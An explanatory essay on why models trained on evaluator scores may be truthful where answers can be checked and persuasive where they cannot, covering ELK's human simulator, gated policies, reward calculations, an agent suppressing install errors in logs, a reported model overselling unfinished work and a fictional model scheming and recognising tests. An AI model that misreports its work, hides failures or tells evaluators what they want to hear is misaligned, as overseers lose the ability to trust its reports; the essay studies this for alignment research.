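# AI models that are truthful where they can be checked and persuasive where they cannot

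## What it means for an answer to be checkable, and why it matters

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict text from a large collection of documents. Developers then train them further by having an evaluator score their answers, which makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common. The evaluator may be a person, a test program, another AI model, or a model that imitates human ratings. It can identify true answers to some questions but not others, so training can directly reward truth on only some of the questions users will later ask. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, do not yet know what a model learns to do on the rest.

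Suppose a user asks an assistant when the astronomer Johann Galle first observed Neptune. The assistant answers September 1846, which the user can confirm in an encyclopedia in under a minute. The user, who runs a small research group, then asks whether a result from experiments on a small AI model will hold for a much larger one. The assistant says yes, in several confident paragraphs. Testing the claim would take months and more money than the group has, so the user reads the answer, finds it reasonable and moves on. If ratings like this user's are used in training, they reward the assistant for being right when the user can check the answer, and for seeming right when the user can't.

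In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes something close to this from his own work. He reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often oversold their work, skipped the harder parts of large tasks and claimed to have finished, mostly on work that a program could not easily check. Yet when he asked directly whether the model had completed all its instructions, it typically answered at once that it had not. Greenblatt guesses that the cause is how developers grade hard-to-check tasks in training, and he warns that his own use of the models is unusual. His report is one expert's experience, not a controlled comparison, but it gives a reason to investigate the question.

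### How training on judgements works

A model's *policy* is the rule, learned in training, by which it turns inputs into answers. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, lay out the loop that changes it. The model samples several answers to a prompt. The evaluator gives each one a number, the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely, and the loop starts again with new samples. Over many rounds the policy moves towards a maximum of

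average of [ r(x, y) / c − D(π ‖ π₀) ]

where x is a prompt, y an answer sampled from the policy π, r(x, y) the reward and c a scaling constant. The last term, D, measures how far π has drifted from the starting policy π₀ (it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions) and keeps the model from wandering into gibberish that happens to score well. Truth appears nowhere in this expression. It can influence the outcome only through r, and r depends on what the evaluator was able to notice.

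The loop can strengthen only behavior that the model already produces occasionally. Clay and colleagues rewarded models for producing one exact line of film dialogue and gave nothing for near misses. A model that initially produced the line about 3.5% of the time learned to do so reliably, after about 40 training steps without progress. A smaller model that started at about 0.5% never learned it. Rewarding partial progress can overcome this limit. The limit probably matters less for ordinary questions, because language models already produce both plain admissions of ignorance and fluent bluffs, and either can become more common if the evaluator rewards it.

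The reward can come from different sources. The older method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between answers and use them to train a *reward model*, a second network that scores any piece of text by how good people would find it. Finally, they run the loop above with the reward model as evaluator. Lambert's example of a prompt that suits this method is a request to explain opportunity cost, which has no answer key and needs a score that blends clarity, accuracy, completeness and helpfulness. The reward model learns the raters' habits along with their knowledge. Aditya Singhal, an applied scientist at Amazon, told Fortune (2026) that human graders favoured longer answers because these looked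 more thorough, and that models therefore learned to write longer answers.

The newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), replaces the evaluator with a program. If the model is asked for the sum of all primes below 20, it receives a reward of 1 if its final answer is 77 and 0 otherwise. If it is asked for a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, it receives 1 if the code passes a set of unit tests, which are short programs that compare the function's output with known values. A test program "can't be flattered", as *What Broke & Why* (2026) puts it, whereas a learned scorer is an approximation with errors that the model being trained can find.

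Flattery cannot change a test's result, but a wrong program can still pass. Lambert's Fibonacci tests check only three inputs, 0, 1 and 10, so a function that merely stored those three results would pass them all. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) treats such checks as one-sided because a failure is good evidence of an error, while a pass shows only that the available checks detected none. An evaluator may therefore still be unable to recognise a correct solution to a coding task that comes with tests.

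Programs of this kind also cannot check correctness for "the vast majority of real-world tasks", according to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), and developers have turned to rubrics for those tasks. A rubric splits quality into separate criteria, an AI judge assesses each one, and a formula combines the results into a reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that this method depends heavily on the quality of the judge. One of Lambert's sample rubrics illustrates the problem. The prompt asks for five obscure ancient artefacts for a museum exhibit. Any judge can count the artefacts and see that each comes with a description. The rubric also calls for accurate information, but because the artefacts are obscure, a judge may have no way to tell accurate history from plausible invention.

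### Checkable for whom, and with what

A question is *checkable* if the evaluator, with the time, skill and tools it has, can reliably tell a right answer from a wrong one. Otherwise it is *uncheckable*, even if a better evaluator could tell. Checkability therefore depends on both the question and the evaluator.

Tools are the most visible influence on which answers can be checked. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses Neptune as an example. Astronomers had inferred the planet's existence and position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but it was too faint to see with the naked eye. One night in September 1846, Galle pointed a telescope at the predicted spot and observed the planet directly, which also let him correct the predicted position by one degree.

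The same answer can be checkable for one person and not for another, even when both have the same data, because they differ in skill. Friedl and colleagues describe a drone that streams its laser range measurements to a human operator. The operator sees every point the drone measures but can't interpret them, so the operator can't check a claim about the shape of an object ahead, though a specialist might do so routinely. Time matters too, since a rater with two minutes per answer can't follow a long proof that they could work through in an afternoon.

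The difficulty of a task does not determine whether its answer can be checked. Sudoku is the standard example of a task that is slow to solve but quick to check, and Wei uses it in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier’s Law* to introduce this asymmetry. A model may take a long time to solve a hard grid, but a child can confirm the solution by reading along the rows, columns and boxes.

An answer can also be easy to produce but hard to check. Suppose a manager asks an AI assistant that has read the company's entire e-mail archive whether any message ever promised a certain customer a refund. If the assistant reads quickly and misses little, it can easily produce the correct answer. Whether the manager can check that answer depends on what it is. If the answer is yes, the assistant can point to the message and the manager can open it. If the answer is no, the manager would have to read the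 whole archive to confirm it.

People also confuse vagueness with uncheckability. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) separates *crisp* tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from *fuzzy* ones, which do not. Deciding whether a photograph contains a bus is fuzzy, because nobody can write down exactly what makes something look like a bus, but people still do it well. The worrying cases are the fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding what a set of safety experiments implies about the next, more capable model.

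Systematic errors matter because averaging over enough raters can cancel random errors but not a bias they share, and training then pushes answers towards that bias. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that on hard-to-supervise tasks human approval does not establish correctness, and that training for approval will concentrate a model's remaining mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed must carry light. Physicists had enough intelligence and time, but they lacked the right experiment until Michelson and Morley ran it in 1887, and even then the idea was not fully discredited until special relativity in 1905.

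### Truthful, honest and persuasive

An answer is *truthful* if it is true. It is *honest* if it states what the model itself takes to be most likely. Friedl and colleagues make this exact. Let Y be the fact in question and let P be the probabilities that the model assigns, given everything it has observed. The answer y is truthful if Y = y. It is honest if

P(Y = y) ≥ P(Y = y′) for every alternative y′.

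Truthfulness depends only on the world, while honesty depends on how the answer relates to the model's own picture of the world. The definition assumes that the model has something like beliefs, but not that it intends anything. Friedl and colleagues treat these beliefs in a common-sense way and represent them as a causal model of the environment.

Their running example is a model that answers questions about the weather from a station's reports, and extending it shows how honesty and truth can differ. Suppose the station's wind gauge jams and reads zero. If the model has no sign of the fault, "no wind" is an honest answer, even on a windy day when it is false. Now suppose the model has evidence of the fault and its best guess is a stiff breeze, but the rater reads the same jammed gauge. The rater will approve of "no wind", and a model that gives that answer to win approval is dishonest,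 even if the day happens to be calm and the answer is true.

A *persuasive* answer, one chosen because it will convince the evaluator, can still be true. On most ordinary questions, the truth is probably among the more convincing things to say. This complicates any attempt to catch the behaviour, because a process that selects for approval can reach the truth by luck, and wrong answers to uncheckable questions may be honest mistakes.

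Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, a capable enough model with enough information to work out the answer will always guess correctly, so its honest answers are exactly the truthful ones. This gives trainers a reason to reward truthful answers wherever they can recognise them, in the hope that the model will be honest everywhere. Whether that hope is justified depends on what other behaviour would have earned the same rewards.

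### Two policies, one set of marks

An *honest policy* reports the model's best guess on every item, checkable or not. A *conditional policy* gives truthful answers on checkable items and the answers most likely to win approval on uncheckable ones. The term covers any mechanism that produces this behaviour. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* quotes a description of this behaviour from *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast in which a model called Agent-3 is "Only honest about things the training process can verify."

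On every item the evaluator can judge, the two policies look the same. Friedl and colleagues illustrate this with a model that learns to say whether pieces of code are correct, using labels from a human engineer. Assume the engineer labels every training example correctly. The model might learn to report whether the code works. It might equally learn to report what the engineer would say. Both fit the labels perfectly, and they part only on code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to find. (These are not the only policies that fit such a record.)

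Training a model on more examples labeled by the same person does not ensure that it learns to tell the truth, as Scott Alexander shows in *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022). He imagines training a model to stop repeating superstitions, such as the one about broken mirrors and bad luck. With only a few examples, the model might learn to dismiss every question as superstition, including one about sticking a fork in an electrical socket. A wider range of questions rules that out, but the model could still learn to say what the questioner thinks is true, because the questioner wrote the labels.

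In a made-up example, a rater marks an assistant's answers to 100 questions, each of which has a right answer, but can check only 70 of them. The rater approves right answers and rejects wrong ones on those 70, and approves any convincing answer on the other 30. An assistant with the honest policy gives its best guess on all 100. An assistant with the conditional policy does the same on the 70 but gives whatever it predicts the rater will accept on the other 30.

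On the 70 questions the rater can check, the two assistants give the same answers, right and wrong, and get the same marks. A developer couldn't tell them apart by rechecking those answers or by adding 7,000 more questions that the rater can check. On the other 30, the rater approves both correct answers and convincing wrong ones. Those marks still feed into training, and how the rater awards them determines which of the two policies scores higher.

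## The policies that fit the same training record

In 2021 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described how a model might come to behave like either of those two assistants. He imagined an AI that learns to make money for its owner while also learning to answer questions about the world. To teach it to answer questions, people choose ones they can reliably answer themselves and train the AI to match their answers. The AI then buys a stock because it expects two companies to announce a merger. The owner, who has heard nothing about a merger, asks what is happening at the two companies.

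Christiano hopes that the AI has learned the *intended policy*, his name for the honest policy, which would mention the merger. He worries that the AI has instead learned the *instrumental policy*, which games the loss. (A loss is a reward turned upside down, a number that training pushes down.) On a question x, the instrumental policy gives

the answer y for which L(x, y) is smallest,

where L(x, y) is the loss that the trainers' method would assign to y. In effect it replaces the owner's question with another one, about which answer would please the trainers most.

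When the trainers know the answer, the truth gets the lowest loss, so the instrumental policy tells the truth. When they don't, it gives whatever they would find most believable, which might be a few bland sentences about market conditions. The instrumental policy is therefore already a conditional policy, even though nobody taught the AI to sort questions into checkable and uncheckable ones. It follows the same rule in both cases, which is to give the answer that scores best.

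Asking whether a model is "honest or deceptive" conflates the pattern in its answers with the mechanism that produces it. Quite different mechanisms can make a model truthful where it can be checked and persuasive where it cannot. The distinction matters because these mechanisms lead to different behavior when circumstances change, for instance when a better evaluator takes over.

### Two reporters for one vault

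*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the contrast with a simple case. An AI runs the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. The AI's core is a predictor that takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People watch the predicted footage and approve the plans that appear to end well.

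Some plans fail even though the camera footage looks perfect. For example, a thief might put a picture of the diamond in front of the lens. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. The designers therefore add a *reporter*, a second output that shares the predictor's computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. They can train the reporter only on situations that people fully understand, and they hope it will also answer honestly in others.

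Two reporters would do equally well in that training. In simplified notation, they are

direct translator: answer = A(q, t(z))

human simulator: answer = A(q, h(v, a)).

Here q is the question, z is the predictor's full picture of events, and t translates that picture into human concepts. The function h gives what a person would conclude after seeing the video v and the actions a, and A extracts the answer to q. Suppose the predictor tracks what occupies every point in space, while a person thinks of the diamond as in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. The direct translator searches the points for the diamond and picks the matching option. The human simulator ignores the points and works out what a person would believe after watching the video.

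The human simulator's answer depends only on v and a, so it must give the same answer about a real diamond and a clever fake if both produce the same footage after the same actions. The direct translator can give different answers because z differs between the two cases. In training, t(z) and h(v, a) always agree, so both reporters have the same loss, and Christiano and colleagues say it is not obvious which one training would produce. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, compares the outcome to a coin flip.

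This thought experiment assumes a predictor that reasons with an explicit network of probabilities. Christiano and colleagues accept that a real predictor would be messier, but they doubt that this would make an honest reporter easier to train. Their argument includes no estimate of how often training produces each reporter.

Policies other than these two also fit the training record. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more, since a human simulator's answers vary too little. But a reporter could use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories consistent with the footage, and its answers would then vary a lot without following the truth.

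### Five explanations for one wrong answer

A hypothetical assistant answers questions about a company's supply contracts, some of which are in English and some in Polish. The rater who scores it reads only English, so they can check answers about the English contracts against the text but can judge answers about the Polish ones only by whether they sound right. One Polish contract has an unusual clause that lets the supplier raise prices mid-year. The assistant has the full text, yet it tells the rater that prices are fixed until December. It has never made such a mistake about an English contract.

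The assistant may be an *evaluator simulator*, which gives the answer it predicts the evaluator would judge correct. This is the same as the human simulator, except that the evaluator could also be a reward model or a test program. It follows the same rule whether or not the evaluator can check the answer. If the contract is in English, the rater would check the clause, so the assistant gives the answer that matches the clause. If the contract is in Polish, the rater would rely on what contracts usually contain, so the assistant bases its answer on that too.

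A *gated policy* produces the same answers by using two separate behaviours and a learned switch between them. The assistant reports the clause if the document is in English and writes something agreeable if it is in Polish. The language acts as a *checkability cue*, a feature of the input that indicates how likely the rater is to catch a falsehood. Kokotajlo (2025), in *AI Goals Forecast*, calls the general form an if-else compromise, in which a system pursues one goal in some contexts and a different goal in the rest. He compares it to a corporation that follows its humanitarian mission when the mission's demands are blatantly obvious and otherwise does whatever makes the most money. He contrasts this with a weighted compromise, which always balances both goals. A model that weighed honesty against approval would presumably become less truthful gradually as the risk of exposure fell, whereas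 a gated one would change abruptly.

Kokotajlo gave an 80% chance that if-else compromises would feature prominently in the goals of an AI able to replace human research engineers. Two colleagues gave 90% and 80%. They were guessing about goals in general, not honesty, and describe themselves as extremely uncertain. A small experiment that Kokotajlo recounts does show that training can create a switch nobody wanted. Researchers trained a tiny neural network to find cheese in a maze, always placing the cheese somewhere in the top-right area. When they moved the cheese elsewhere, the network went past it to the top-right corner. It had learned to go to the corner first and look for cheese only once it was there, although going directly to the cheese would have scored just as well in training.

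The assistant might also have no representation of the rater. Raters rewarded accurate reports of clauses in English contracts and smooth, conventional summaries of Polish ones, and the model learned a habit for each. This *patchwork of habits* lacks the single distinction that governs a gated policy, so the model could be truthful in some uncheckable domains and careless in some checkable ones. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Article review*, which covers a paper on latent knowledge, argues that rewards strengthen particular computations inside the network, so a flaw in the grading need not produce a policy that exploits it. On this view, a habit of honest reporting learned on English contracts might carry over to Polish ones, though nothing guarantees that it will.

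Alternatively, the assistant might be honest about English contracts because lying about them would endanger some further goal, such as staying in use. It would tell pleasing falsehoods about Polish contracts when doing so helped it reach the same goal. Unlike an evaluator simulator, this assistant would seek approval only as a means, so it would give an answer the rater disliked if that was necessary to achieve its goal.

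Finally, the assistant may have misread the clause. It could be honest everywhere but worse at Polish legal language, in which case "fixed until December" was its best guess. Such mistakes will often be more common on uncheckable items, because questions that are hard to check are often hard to answer too. Training can widen the gap in accuracy, since the rater corrected the assistant's misreadings in English but could not correct them in Polish. Measures of truthfulness usually mix honesty with accuracy, as does a list of the assistant's right and wrong answers. *A benchmark for measuring honesty in AI systems* introduces MASK, a set of more than 1,000 scenarios for testing honesty separately from accuracy.

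A real model could combine several of these mechanisms, and Ryan Greenblatt suspects mixed motivations in the models he uses.

### Where "deceptive" is the wrong word

To deceive someone, in the ordinary sense, is to try to make them believe something false. Of the five mechanisms, only honesty as a means plainly fits. The misreading assistant isn't trying to mislead anyone. A habit of writing smooth summaries has no aim, and an assistant with that habit may have no settled view of what the Polish clause means.

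Anthropic's November 2025 work on honesty and lie detection uses *lie* in a broader technical sense, for any statement that a model generates and believes to be false. By that definition, the evaluator simulator lies about the Polish contract if it understood the clause, whether or not it aims to mislead. In 2026 Anthropic used a test that doesn't require judging intent. Researchers asked a model a question in a neutral setting, applied pressure to answer differently, and checked whether the two answers conflicted. Similarly, in the vault example, Christiano and colleagues want the reporter to reveal whether the camera shows the real room, which doesn't require settling whether the AI is "lying".

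Early in *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), a company's alignment team wonders whether its well-behaved model is robustly committed to honesty, treats honesty as a means to something else, or has learned to be honest only about what the evaluation process can check. The team cannot look inside the model to find out.

A later model, Agent-3, passes the company's honesty tests on well-defined machine-learning tasks, where researchers can tell honest answers from dishonest ones and train accordingly. On more philosophical questions, it tells users what they want to hear and may have no true assessment of its own. AI 2027 describes Agent-3 as "misaligned but not adversarially so". Its successor, Agent-4, is also unreliable where nobody can check, but it knows that its goals differ from the company's and schemes to protect them.

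In the story, a model can also become conditionally honest without planning to. Training first gives Agent-3 the identity of an honest assistant. Further training on difficult tasks then stretches the meaning of "honest" until being honest no longer interferes with those tasks, for example by exempting claims whose truth the model is unsure of. Such a model could sincerely describe itself as honest. The story is a forecast, so it illustrates this mechanism but is not evidence for it.

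None of this makes the assistant's answer less costly to a company that signs the Polish contract. But describing the behavior as a plan or as a habit affects what people expect the model to do next. A model with a plan may look for ways around a new safeguard, while a model with a habit will behave as before until someone retrains it.

### How each mechanism responds to a change

Consider three separate trials. In the first, a bilingual rater takes over and the developer tells the assistant so. In the second, the developer announces an audit in which a professional translator will check the answer next month. In the third, the developer says that nobody will score the answer. The table gives each policy's likely response on items that the original rater couldn't check, except where it mentions checkable ones. It assumes that the model believes what it is told and receives no further training.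 The entries are deductions from how each mechanism works, not experimental results.

| Policy | A more skilled evaluator takes over | The developer announces an audit | The developer says nobody will score the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest policy | No change | No change | No change |
| Evaluator simulator | Truthful where the new evaluator can judge, unless it simulates only the old one | Truthful if it predicts the audit's verdict; otherwise no change | No change: still what an evaluator would accept |
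| Gated policy | Truthful only if the cue reflects the new evaluator's skill | Truthful if the announcement flips the switch | Persuasion may spread to checkable items |
| Patchwork of habits | No change | Little or no change | Little or no change |
| Honesty as a means | Truthful where the new evaluator could expose a lie | Truthful if failing the audit would harm its goal | False wherever that serves its goal, including on checkable items |
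| Honest but less accurate | No change | No change, or fewer errors from extra care | No change |

An honest model's best guess about a contract doesn't depend on who will read it, so a bilingual rater changes nothing except perhaps how much legal detail the answer includes. If the model misread Polish before, it still does. An evaluator simulator changes its answer if it simulates whoever is scoring, because a bilingual rater would look up the clause. If it learned to imitate one particular rater, being told about another makes no difference. A gated policy that depends on the document's language also stays the same, while one that depends on descriptions of the rater would change. Habits depend on the type of contract, so they persist. A model that is honest for the sake of a further goal now has a reason to get the Polish clause right. The comparison works only before the new rater's scores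 are used in training, since those scores would push all these policies towards the truth about Polish contracts.

The audit separates the policies slightly differently because the ordinary rater stays in place. An evaluator simulator that predicts this rater's verdict repeats its old answer, while one that predicts the final verdict, including the audit, gives the true answer. A gated policy becomes truthful if the announcement works as a checkability cue. In a patchwork, the announcement matters only if some habit responds to talk of audits. The model with a further goal compares what it would lose by failing the audit with what it would gain from the falsehood. An honest policy has no reason to change its answer, although a less accurate model might read the clause more carefully after a warning and catch its mistake. Because that correction would look like an admission of deception, a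 test that separates persuasion from honest error has to allow for it.

Removing the score has the least obvious effects. Kokotajlo distinguishes an AI that seeks reinforcement from one that does whatever would have been reinforced had training continued. An evaluator simulator resembles the second kind, so it keeps giving convincing answers when nobody is scoring, and these are still true on English contracts. Kokotajlo finds it unclear what an AI that seeks only reinforcement would do when none is available. The announcement makes a gated policy persuasive on English contracts too if its switch depends on the chance of exposure, but not if it depends on language. Habits continue because they never depended on expecting a score. A model with a further goal loses its reason to be truthful about either kind of contract, unless it suspects a trick. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 recognises the company's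 tests because they are shorter and simpler than its real work, and it behaves well in them. The honest policy and its less accurate version should behave as before.

These trials can rule out honesty more easily than they can confirm it. If the assistant revises its answer about the Polish contract as soon as it is told of an audit, the cause could be extra care or approval-seeking, and further tests could show which. If it never changes its answer, it might be honest, but it might also be following a habit or simulating a rater who is no longer there.

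### Which policy comes naturally

Christiano opens *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* (2021) by asking whether systems that learn to answer honestly where people can check will also do so where they can't. After seven years of conversations with machine-learning researchers, he had the impression that a large fraction of the optimists about alignment expected to find a way to make this work once models were smart enough. He thought many alignment researchers were very sceptical of the whole project. These impressions predate ChatGPT and didn't come from a survey.

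*Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* describes an alternative, "optimism about scalable oversight", the view that AI can help people judge answers they could not judge alone, for instance by summarising the arguments on both sides. If this works, people could check answers to more questions, and less would depend on how a model behaves on the questions they still cannot check.

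The case for honesty as the natural outcome starts from the premise that a model that can predict the footage from the vault must have worked out what happens inside it. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that the most natural way for such a model to answer questions is to put that understanding directly into words. "Answer as well as you can" also looks to many people like a simpler rule than "work out what the trainers believe and repeat it".

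Sceptics reply that the translation may be the difficult part. A model that predicts people for other reasons already has most of what an evaluator simulator needs, but might have to build a translator from scratch. Language models complicate both positions, because learning to predict human text gives them much practice at simulating people. In *AI 2027*, the same practice gives a model a good grasp of human concepts, which training can draw on to form an honest assistant.

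An honest answer also requires some knowledge of people. A commenter on Christiano's argument pointed out that a true answer can be worded in many ways, so a model trained to match human answers has to predict which wording a person would choose. Christiano responded that trainers could instead compare two answers and update the model only when one is clearly worse. *A problem and three ideas* explains that the comparisons must be this clear-cut because when labels contain errors, the instrumental policy reproduces them and so outperforms the intended policy. In the contract example, a rater who marks a true answer about a Polish clause as wrong penalises the honest assistant but not the evaluator simulator.

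Christiano argued that a weak model predicts its evaluator badly, so it may do worse in training by gaming the loss than by answering honestly. A model that understands people and its own training well no longer has this handicap. Honest behaviour in a weaker model may therefore show only that it was bad at gaming the loss.

Even a capable model need not end up pursuing approval. Kokotajlo presents the main argument that it will, which is that any other aim must sometimes score lower, and training will then correct it. He also replies that conflicts between the intended behaviour and the score may be rare, that training lasts for a finite number of steps, and that people learn through reinforcement too, yet few are obsessed with their own reinforcement. Much therefore depends on how often an honest answer scores lower than a persuasive one, and by how much.

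## Working out which policy the reward favours

How often a model loses reward by being honest depends on what the developer does with questions the evaluator can't judge. If the developer scores the answers anyway, training rewards whatever convinces the evaluator. If the developer leaves those questions out, no answer to them affects the reward, so the reward doesn't determine how the model will answer such questions later. People often discuss these situations as one problem, but an argument about one may not apply to the other.

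Developers often score such answers because finding out the truth costs too much. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) distinguishes an answer's correctness, the rating a person would give it and the reward that training actually uses. Establishing correctness typically takes experts with no time limit, which is too expensive for large-scale training. Most RLHF relies on a reward model because even ordinary human ratings cost too much to collect for every sampled answer. A developer who trains only on problems with an answer key leaves out the uncheckable questions, but the same model can go through both kinds of training.

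### Adding up the reward

The made-up rater described earlier marked 100 questions and could check 70 of them. The rater made no errors on those 70 and approved any convincing answer to the other 30. Real raters are less consistent, so this example now assumes that the rater approves answers at the following rates, which are also made up.

| | True answer | Persuasive falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| 70 checkable questions | 95% | 50% |
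| 30 uncheckable questions | 60% | 85% |

Suppose also that the model knows the right answer to every question, and that an approved answer earns 1 and a rejected one 0. The average rewards are then

honest policy: 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.845

persuasion everywhere: 0.7 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.605

conditional policy: 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.92.

A model that misleads the rater everywhere does much worse than an honest one. Falsehood increases the reward only if the model confines it to the 30 questions the rater can't check. The conditional policy's advantage over the honest one is the share of questions that can't be checked times the gap in approval on them, here 0.3 × 0.25, or 0.075.

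To earn this advantage, the model has to tell the two groups of questions apart, and it will sometimes get this wrong. Suppose it misjudges a share e of the questions in each group. A mistake on a checkable question replaces an answer with a 95% chance of approval by one with a 50% chance, which costs 0.45. A mistake on an uncheckable question costs 0.25, because the model gives the true answer where a falsehood would have done better. The average reward falls to

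0.92 − e × (0.7 × 0.45 + 0.3 × 0.25) = 0.92 − 0.39e.

This stays above 0.845 as long as e is below 0.075 / 0.39, or about 19%. The model can therefore misjudge almost one question in five and still earn more than an honest model. The limit depends heavily on how common uncheckable questions are. With the same approval rates, the limit falls to about 6% if only 10 questions in 100 are uncheckable and rises to about 45% if 60 are.

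The 19% figure assumes that the model errs equally often in both directions. A cautious model might instead tell persuasive falsehoods only when it is highly confident that nobody can check, and otherwise answer truthfully. Its only mistakes would then be truthful answers to uncheckable questions, so it would never get less reward than the honest policy, and it would get more as soon as it recognised a single uncheckable question. On these numbers, conditional dishonesty could get more reward than honesty long before a model could reliably tell which questions the rater can check.

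This result depends on the rater preferring persuasive falsehoods to true answers on the uncheckable questions. If the rater also approved 85% of true answers to those questions, the honest policy would earn 0.92 too, and the conditional policy would fall behind as soon as it mistook a checkable question for an uncheckable one. A high *false positive rate*, the share of wrong answers that the rater accepts as right, is therefore not enough to make the reward favour dishonesty. A rater who approves every answer to the 30 uncheckable questions rewards true and false answers equally. Dishonesty earns more only if the true answer looks worse to the rater than the false one, as it might when it is surprising, unwelcome or full of caveats.

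The example's simplifications could move the result in either direction. The gap may be wider when the model doesn't know the answer, because the honest reply is then to admit ignorance, and raters may like that even less than an awkward truth. An evaluator simulator could also earn more than 0.92, since it would keep the true answer wherever the truth was more convincing. But training penalises drift from the starting policy, and if that policy was already honest, an advantage as small as 0.075 might not outweigh the penalty.

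A developer would ideally measure these approval rates before training. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, did something similar in a setting where a program could compute the true reward exactly. They weakened the verifier in seven ways, such as by replacing it with an AI judge or letting it see only final outcomes, and trained models against each version. An audit of the verifier's errors, combined with a short pilot measuring how often its reward hit the maximum, predicted which kind of policy a run would produce. But such an audit compares the verifier's answers with true ones, which the developer doesn't have for uncheckable questions.

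### Paying for a verdict without checking it

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) tested a similar comparison by training small models and setting the rewards themselves. In one task, a model judges whether a Python function is correct. As with the search of the e-mail archive, the evaluator can check only one of the two possible answers. If the model answers that the function is buggy, it can supply an input on which the function fails, and a program can confirm the failure. No set of tests can confirm the answer that the function is correct.

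The reward paid b for the verdict "correct" without checking it, and r for an input that really did expose a bug. On a buggy function, calling it correct therefore earns b for certain. Looking for the bug earns r with probability p, the rate at which the model's proposed inputs work, and nothing otherwise. Looking for the bug pays better on average when

p × r / b > 1.

On the 30 uncheckable questions in the made-up example, the equivalent ratio is 0.60 / 0.85, or about 0.7.

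Bottman and Oblomkov measured p before training and then trained models on both sides of this threshold in seven conditions. The conditions included two code models, as well as logic problems and school mathematics, where the guaranteed reward went to "I don't know". No model trained with a ratio above 1 had abandoned the honest attempt by the end of its run. In most runs well below 1, the model ended up taking the guaranteed reward almost every time. For one set of logic problems, the researchers also trained a simple classifier, before the main training, to read the truth from the network's internal activity. The classifier could still separate the two kinds of case after the models had stopped being honest, so the models still represented a distinction they no longer reported.

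The comparison was less reliable close to the threshold, where some runs with a ratio just below 1 recovered because the model got better at finding valid evidence during training. Raising the reward for the honest verdict also caused errors, and at a ratio of 3 both code models ended up calling about half of the correct programs buggy. The results support the idea that relative rewards determine whether small models bluff, but they don't show what the rewards are in the training of a commercial assistant, where no one sets b and r by hand.

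### Evaluators who see only part of the work

A rater may also misjudge work because they did not see most of it. When a model carries out a task on a computer, for example, the rater may see only a log or a final report. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analysed what RLHF rewards under these conditions.

In the main example, an AI agent installs a graphics driver and may then try to install CUDA, software that lets programs run calculations on a graphics card. The rater sees only the log. If the agent tries to install CUDA in the normal way, the log shows whether the installation succeeded. The agent can instead add a command that suppresses error messages, so that a failure does not appear in the log. It can also stop after installing the driver, which produces the same log as a hidden failure.

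The rater values a working driver at 1 and a working copy of CUDA at a further 10. A failed attempt lowers the total by 5, and hiding the failure lowers it by another 1. In one case that Lang and colleagues work through, the CUDA installation succeeds half the time. When the rater sees a silent log, they think it equally likely that the agent stopped (a total of 1) or hid a failure (a total of −5). The rater therefore values a silent log at −2, compared with −4 for an openly reported failure.

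| | Success | Failure, true value | Failure, as the rater sees it | Average true value | Average apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install with normal logging | 11 | −4 | −4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install and hide any errors | 11 | −5 | −2 | 3.0 | 4.5 |

The rater would prefer normal logging if they could see everything, but their ratings favour hiding errors. Making the rater somewhat more suspicious doesn't change this, because an openly reported failure is certainly bad, whereas silence leaves some chance that nothing went wrong. In this case, hiding errors earns a higher rating until the rater thinks that more than five in six silent logs (about 83%) conceal a failure. The more the rater dislikes concealment, the lower this threshold. If the penalty for hiding a failure were 5 instead of 1, a suspicion of 50% would be enough to remove the incentive.

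Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. A policy shows it if, on average, the rater overestimates its performance by more than that of a reference policy, and it looks better as a result. Here the reference policy is normal logging, which the rater judges accurately. The rater overestimates the performance of the policy that hides errors by 1.5.

A more suspicious rater can cause a different failure. Suppose that CUDA installs successfully only one time in ten, and that the rater assumes 90% of silent logs conceal a failure. The agent should stop after installing the driver, which is worth 1. But stopping leaves a silent log, which the rater values at −4.4. Attempting the installation with normal logging is worth −2.5 on average, and the rater values it accurately, so it gets the better rating. Training then favours an agent that attempts an installation it should have skipped,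 in order to show that it isn't hiding anything. This is *overjustification*, in which a policy gets the rater to underestimate it less but does worse work as a result. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

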